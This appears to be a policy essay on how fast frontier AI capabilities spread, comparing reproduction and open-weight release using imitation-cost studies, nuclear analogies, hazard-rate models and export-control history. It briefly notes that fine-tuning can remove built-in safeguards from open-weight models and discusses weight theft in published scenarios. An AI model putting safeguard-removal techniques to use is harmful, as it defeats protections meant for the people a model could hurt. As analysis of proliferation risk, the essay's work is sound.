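Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what innovation cost. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that it hadn't disclosed in its patents. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs.

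The 70% figure is not a lag. Mansfield counts imitation time from the day the imitator starts its own research. If the original took T months and the imitator starts s months after its launch, the lag is

L = s + 0.7T

For a model that took 12 months to develop, an imitator that starts on launch day is 8.4 months behind. One that starts three months before the launch (s = −3), because it heard a rumour or was already working on the same idea, is 5.4 months behind. These results are close to the lags of recent open-weight models, but that may be a coincidence, since outsiders rarely know T or s.

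Meta's replication of GPT-3 allows a more direct comparison. By Rethink Priorities' estimates, Meta spent about 12% as much as OpenAI on compute, and its project took about 85% as long. Meta therefore saved a much larger share of the cost than Mansfield's typical imitator, but a somewhat smaller share of the time. Part of the cost saving came from better chips, which had little to do with imitation. Mansfield's costs also include everything from research to factories and marketing, while the 12% covers only compute.

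Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money, even with the help of the internet and espionage. They contrast imperial Germany, which managed to build a rival to Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought*, with China, which was struggling to make jet fighters as good as America's. Scholars in their field had commonly believed that latecomers catch up easily because they get the leaders' research for free. Gilli and Gilli say in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) that a country still has to go through long and expensive trial and error.

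Language models have so far resembled Mansfield's products more than fighter jets. A few Chinese companies with much smaller budgets have stayed within months of the public frontier. One likely reason is that a model is software, so its developer can test an idea without building an engine or risking a pilot. The argument about complexity could become more relevant to AI, because a modern agent depends on thousands of simulated environments and much supporting software, and its developer publishes little about either.

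### What goes wrong with the wrong comparison

Claude Mythos Preview shows how each set of cases can mislead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. A forecaster reasoning from the atomic bomb would have expected the next similar model to take years and to belong to another giant organisation. The next owner was a giant organisation, OpenAI, but it had its model within weeks. By about the fifth month Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone with enough chips could run and that came close to Mythos Preview at hacking.

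For several months, no comparable model was available to download, and Anthropic's partners used that time to look for flaws in critical software. A forecaster thinking of PGP would have made the opposite mistake, expecting the capability to be everywhere within days, and would have thought this work pointless.

Scarcity can last much longer than that. GPT-3-like models stayed mostly inside large laboratories for about two years, and EternalBlue stayed out of public reach for longer. People easily forget such cases because they tend to hear about secret software only after it becomes public.

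The two mistakes also lead to different counting errors. A forecaster who reasons from nuclear history is inclined to count builders, which works while everyone keeps their weights private, but the number of builders hardly matters after a release. Reasoning from file-sharing instead leads a forecaster to count downloads, which greatly overstates how many people can run a model the size of K3 and misses everyone who uses it through a hosting company.

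### Where even the right comparison fails

Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how quickly AI models become easier to reproduce. The American bomb project took about three years, and China's, which began more than a decade later, took nine. But by most estimates, the compute needed to match a given AI model falls several-fold each year.

The inputs also differ. A country that enriches uranium to bomb grade or extracts plutonium attracts attention because ordinary nuclear power requires neither. In AI, the same chips can train a model for hacking or a customer-service chatbot. A country that wants a bomb usually has to build its own plant, whereas a newcomer to AI can sometimes rent all the chips it needs by the hour.

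The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is what a newcomer can do after succeeding. When China tested its bomb in 1964, the number of nuclear powers rose from four to five. China could hand over a design, as it reportedly did to Pakistan, but it could not distribute working bombs over the internet. An AI developer that has reproduced a model can publish the weights the same day. The fifth developer to reach a capability may therefore add one new holder or many thousands, so a forecaster has to consider what that developer is likely to do with the weights.

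A company can also learn from a rival's finished model through distillation, which roughly means sending the model questions and training its own model on the answers. Bomb programmes had no equivalent, so Soviet scientists couldn't have learned from a finished American bomb in this way.

The copying cases are also imperfect comparisons for released AI models. EternalBlue became less useful as people installed Microsoft's patch. No single patch can make a general-purpose model obsolete, though fixing the software it is used to attack would reduce the harm. The Liberator remained a crude single-shot pistol, whereas people can improve a released model by training it further.

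### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Public debate has paid more attention to how dangerous AI is and who should regulate it than to how it spreads. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited the same agency as an example, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for something similar.

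Some writers defend the nuclear comparison within limits. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses it for the consequences of AI, because both technologies can cause irreversible disasters. It rejects the comparison for how AI spreads, since fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure while released weights are easy to pass on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars use nuclear history and finds it valuable even where the policies don't transfer. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a warning against AI agreements that would lock in one side's lead. Arguello, in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, applies lessons from nuclear non-proliferation directly to open-weight models, which have no "kill switches".

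AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary, rejects the nuclear comparison for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no essential input, like plutonium or enriched uranium, that a few countries can withhold from everyone else. And its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position.

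The point about inputs matters most for spread, but it is only partly right. AI Frontiers notes that smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better methods reduce the number of chips required. This suggests that chip controls can't keep a capability scarce forever. But compute is still the largest expense in training, so limits on chips can plausibly delay reproduction, and AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls cause delay. Its contrast between knowledge that anyone can copy and scarce nuclear materials also overlooks the Soviet and British nuclear programs, which took years even though the explicit knowledge was available.

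An AI developer approaches a rival's level gradually, so the lag a forecaster measures depends on which test they use. The lag between nuclear powers is easier to measure, because a nuclear test has a date and leaves few people in doubt that the country has a bomb. Some uses of AI may still have a threshold, such as breaking into a certain kind of network without human help.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, come closest to treating training and release separately. They see one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, that both need finite physical inputs. They think governments might therefore control who can build the most advanced models, especially as the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They think very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They also note that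 private companies lead the field. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, so an agreement between states would cover the main builders only indirectly.

They still find some nuclear precedents useful. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI that rivals would want each other to have. A developer could build such a lock into a closed model and keep control of it. The lock would be much less useful in an open-weight model, because users can get around built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

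## How should a forecaster combine the two channels?

A forecaster first has to specify the capability, the actor and the date, because different actors can get the same capability years apart. "Will a second company have a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos Preview by June?" is a question about reproduction. "Will a gang that owns one server have such a model by June?" depends mainly on whether somebody publishes or leaks the weights, and on whether the model fits on the server.

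How good the model has to be depends on the task. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions. Neither was a frontier model by June 2026, and Uren thought the man could by then have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on a local machine. The ability to do routine hacking of that kind had already spread, but Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits had not. The man used both models through their developers' services, so he neither copied nor reproduced anything, and a forecaster has to decide whether to count that kind of access as spread.

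### Adding up the routes

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey treats the time until an actor has an adequate model as the shortest of several waits, one for each route. The actor might train a model, steal one, buy access through an intermediary or download a competitor's release:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose route j has a constant hazard rate λⱼ. The chance that it still hasn't delivered a model by time t is e^(−λⱼt). The actor is still waiting only if every route has failed, so if the routes are independent, we can multiply these chances:

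P(T > t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)t)

The two rates can therefore be added, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. An actor with a rate of 0.5 a year for downloading a model and 0.3 a year for training one would wait an average of 2 years by downloading alone and 3.3 years by training alone. With both routes open, the average is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 years.

Commey uses this model to show that withholding weights most delays whoever has the fewest other routes to a comparable model. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After a year without a release, attackers have a 61% chance of having a comparable model and defenders 50%. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. Amateurs who can't train, steal or buy a model have a rate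 close to zero, so they would gain nearly the full 100 points.

The comparison between attackers and defenders can easily reverse. If the attackers' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, publication adds 82 points for the attackers and 22 for the defenders. Even attackers who find substitutes much faster than defenders can gain more from a release if the model is several times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

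A larger gain for defenders doesn't mean that a developer should publish either, because that also depends on how much harm the amateurs do, whether defenders put the model to use, and how bad it is that nobody can recall the weights. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the model closed came out best in 18% of them. The share was 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and 32% with wider ones. He warns against reading these shares as probabilities.

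### A worked example

Suppose a closed laboratory launches a model with a new capability, and three followers try to match it. Each needs at least three months, roughly the time Epoch AI allows for a new training run. After that, each succeeds at a rate of 0.08 a month. Some followers publish their weights as soon as they succeed, and the others never do.

If n followers publish, someone who can only download a model waits on average

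3 + 1 ÷ (0.08 × n) months

If a laboratory can also train its own model, with the same minimum and rate, it has one more route, so n + 1 replaces n.

| Followers that publish | Average wait, download only | Average wait, download or train |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 months | 6.1 months |
| 1 | 15.5 months | 9.3 months |
| 0 | Forever, by this route | 15.5 months |

Followers' decisions to publish matter far more to people who can't train a model than to laboratories that can. If the only follower that would publish decides not to, a laboratory waits about six months longer, but people who rely on downloads never get the capability. If three followers publish and one stops, those people wait only about two months longer.

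The times also vary widely around the averages. With three publishers, there is a 10% chance that the weights are public within 3.4 months and a 10% chance that they take more than 12.6 months. The median is 5.9 months, so a company that plans to finish its defences in six months has slightly worse than even odds of finishing before the weights are public.

Most mistakes will probably come from the inputs. 

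A published lag is easy to misuse because it already measures the fastest of several developers. If a forecaster sees an average lag of 7.2 months and assumes that each of three followers takes that long on average, the fastest of the three will appear to take an average of 4.4 months, which is much too short. Rates for particular actors are even harder to find. Commey points out that the time between two releases, the time an actor needs to get a substitute, and the time until someone carries out an attack are different quantities.

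### When the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that followers act independently. Suppose each of the three has an 80% chance of choosing to publish. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one government chooses for all of them, that chance is 80%. This shared decision lowers the chance that anyone can download the capability within a year from about 80% to 71%.

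This is a realistic worry, since the three open-weight models that followed Mythos Preview in the summer of 2026 all came from Chinese companies. Companies also influence one another. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models partly because of the success of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Meta published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, later moved towards closed ones, and by April 2026 was apparently planning to open its new models "eventually". A forecaster who gives each company a fixed, independent chance of publishing will be too confident that at least one will.

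Constant rates are also unrealistic, because they imply that a follower that has worked on a model for a year is no closer to success than one that has just passed the three-month minimum. In practice, teams learn and training gets cheaper. If each follower's rate starts at 0.08 and rises steadily by 0.01 a month, the average wait falls from 15.5 months to 10.3 with one publisher, and from 7.2 to 6.1 with three.

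Uncertainty about the rate instead lengthens the average wait. If a lone publisher's rate is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.12, the average rate is still 0.08, but the average wait is 19.7 months because the slow case adds more months than the fast case removes.

Most routes also consist of several steps. Steps that happen at the same time take as long as the slowest one, and the times of consecutive steps add up. If a company takes four months to get chips, hires engineers over two of those same months, and then trains for four months, it needs eight months in all. A short computer simulation can handle such cases. It draws a random time for each step, works out when each route would finish, takes the earliest, and repeats this a few thousand times. It can also include events that affect every follower, such as a new export ban.

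Finally, the formula treats a substitute as either adequate or not. Open models approached Mythos Preview in stages, first getting partway through a simulated attack and later building exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did. A forecaster can run the calculation separately for each level of capability. If followers reach a partial version at twice the rate they reach the full one, then with three publishers the partial version would be available after 5.1 months on average, about two months before the full capability.

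### Which measures slow which route?

The table applies four measures to the case with three publishing followers. The effect sizes are invented to show how the routes interact.

| Measure | What it slows | Assumed effect | Average wait for a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Reproduction | Each follower's rate falls from 0.08 to 0.04 | Rises from 7.2 to 11.3 months |
| Monitoring of AI services | Distillation, and so reproduction | Each follower's rate falls from 0.08 to 0.06 | Rises from 7.2 to 8.6 months |
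| Rules on releasing weights | Copying of published models | One of the three followers stops publishing | Rises from 7.2 to 9.3 months |
| Better security | Theft and leaks | A 1% monthly risk of a public leak disappears | Rises from 6.8 to 7.2 months |

Security looks almost useless here only because three followers are about to publish anyway. If none of them ever did, a downloader could get the capability only through a leak, after an average wait of 100 months, and good security would prevent that leak. Security also matters more against a government that steals a model for its own use, since it doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish.

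Chip controls can delay the training of a future model, but as Commey notes, they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. They also work better for limiting who reaches the frontier than for containing a fixed level of capability, a distinction the policy researcher Helen Toner draws in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments can plausibly limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. In a few years, a setup that small may be enough for a capability that needs the large cluster today.

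Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but that their burdens still included decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

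The United States briefly tried to control both chips and weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that revised its chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*). It also covered some closed models trained abroad with chips subject to American export controls, and exporters might have to compare a closed model with a published one to find out whether they needed a licence (National Law Review).

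The exemption made sense, since an export licence can't recall a public file. But it meant that the control on weights could delay copying only until some developer published a comparable model. The rule's chip controls could have delayed that developer's training. Neither control had much time to work. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS promised a replacement. In January 2026 the government also loosened its chip controls, allowing case-by-case review of some exports to China that it had previously presumed it would deny. This probably sped up reproduction, if it had any effect.

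### The adaptation buffer

Instead of permanent restriction, Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when the capability is widely available. In that time, a government could help power companies and water utilities improve their computer security, or it could stockpile protective equipment in case AI helps someone start a pandemic.

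Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Evaluators can also lengthen it by recognising a dangerous capability sooner. In the worked example with three publishers, the buffer lasts 7.2 months on average if it starts at launch. An evaluator who foresees the capability two months before launch extends it to 9.2 months without slowing any follower, which is about as large a gain as persuading one of the three not to publish.

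Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also favour adaptation. They argue that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. The worked example supports their first point. With six publishers the average wait is 5.1 months, and each additional publisher brings it closer to the three-month minimum.

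Uren goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". This is probably right as a long-run forecast for a fixed capability, but it was premature as advice in June 2026. At that time, no open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview at hacking, and Anthropic's partners still had about two months to find and fix flaws before one did.

A buffer helps only if defenders finish something during it. Commey gives the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before a planned public release:

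μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. In his baseline, where defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start works 70% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, it works 11% of the time, and even an endless head start would barely help.

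Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will succeed. The buffer may be too short, several new threats may arrive together, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 through post-training alone suggests the last of these is realistic.

### Theft and release in published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story about an American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026, several competing models, one of them open-weight, match or beat an earlier OpenBrain model. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. A month later, the Chinese government steals Agent-2's weights for DeepCent, China's leading AI company.

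The theft adds only one new holder, since DeepCent has no reason to publish. It also helps DeepCent only once, because by August OpenBrain has better security and newer models. From then on, the Chinese have to train their own models with half as much of the world's computing power as OpenBrain. Other American companies rely on ordinary reproduction, and in July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January.

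Open-weight models hardly appear in the story between early 2026 and September 2027. In reality, an open-weight model came close to the withheld Mythos Preview within about five months. If something similar happened with Agent-2, people around the world would have a comparable model by mid-2027, and the theft would have given China a head start of only a few months over everyone else.

Another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also has DeepCent stealing Agent-2, but OpenBrain's American competitors are only about a month behind, so withholding the model would do much less to keep the capability scarce there.

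The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Other discussions use a single scale from closed to open. Neither approach separates the number of organisations that can train a model from the number that publish one. The worked example shows why a forecaster needs both numbers.

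| Followers | Followers that publish | First follower succeeds | Anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 7.2 months | Never, by this route |
| Three | One | 7.2 months | 15.5 months |
| One | One | 15.5 months | 15.5 months |

A world with three closed followers is more decentralised than a world with one open follower, and its first rival model arrives sooner. But the public gets the capability only in the world with the open follower. A forecaster who ranked the two worlds on a single scale from "closed" to "open" would have to ignore one of these differences.

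### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

The capability gap between a leader and a follower depends on the frontier's speed as well as the follower's lag in months. If the frontier advances at speed v and the follower is L months behind, the gap is roughly v × L. If the frontier's speed doubles and stays there for six months, a six-month lag will then mean twice as large a gap as before.

There is some evidence of such an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the speed-up as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

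Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster might reasonably try both 1.4 and 2 for the frontier as a whole.

The table shows what happens to two followers if the frontier doubles its speed. One unit is a month of progress at the old speed. Both followers start six months behind. The first keeps its old speed, while the second doubles its speed six months after the frontier does.

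| Months since the frontier sped up | Gap, first follower | Lag, first follower | Gap, second follower | Lag, second follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 units | 6 months | 6 units | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 units | 6 months | 9 units | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 units | 6 months | 12 units | 6 months |
| 12 | 18 units | 9 months | 12 units | 6 months |

For the first six months, neither follower's lag changes, because both are still working through levels that the leader passed at the old speed. The first follower's lag starts to grow only after that. A steady lag in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that followers are keeping up with a frontier that accelerated recently.

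Whether followers can keep up depends partly on where the acceleration comes from. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to get roughly ten times as much done, since progress also depends on chips, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of them. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. Followers can't use those models, but they can use whatever the leaders sell and other companies publish. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected them to grow and possibly widen the gap between companies with more and less compute.

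*AI 2027* describes an extreme case. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but AI multiplies the speed of research on training methods by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent. The scenario assumes that methods normally account for about half of progress and that the other half, from more compute, doesn't speed up. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so under these assumptions its two-month lead represents between 11 and 26 months of progress at the normal rate.

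For a fixed capability, the lag in months is still the right measure because it determines how long defenders have before attackers get the model. The gap in capability matters more when the two sides use their best models against each other, or when a leader uses its better model to defend against everyone else's. If the frontier speeds up while the lag stays constant, defenders get no extra time, but those with access to the leading models may get much better tools.
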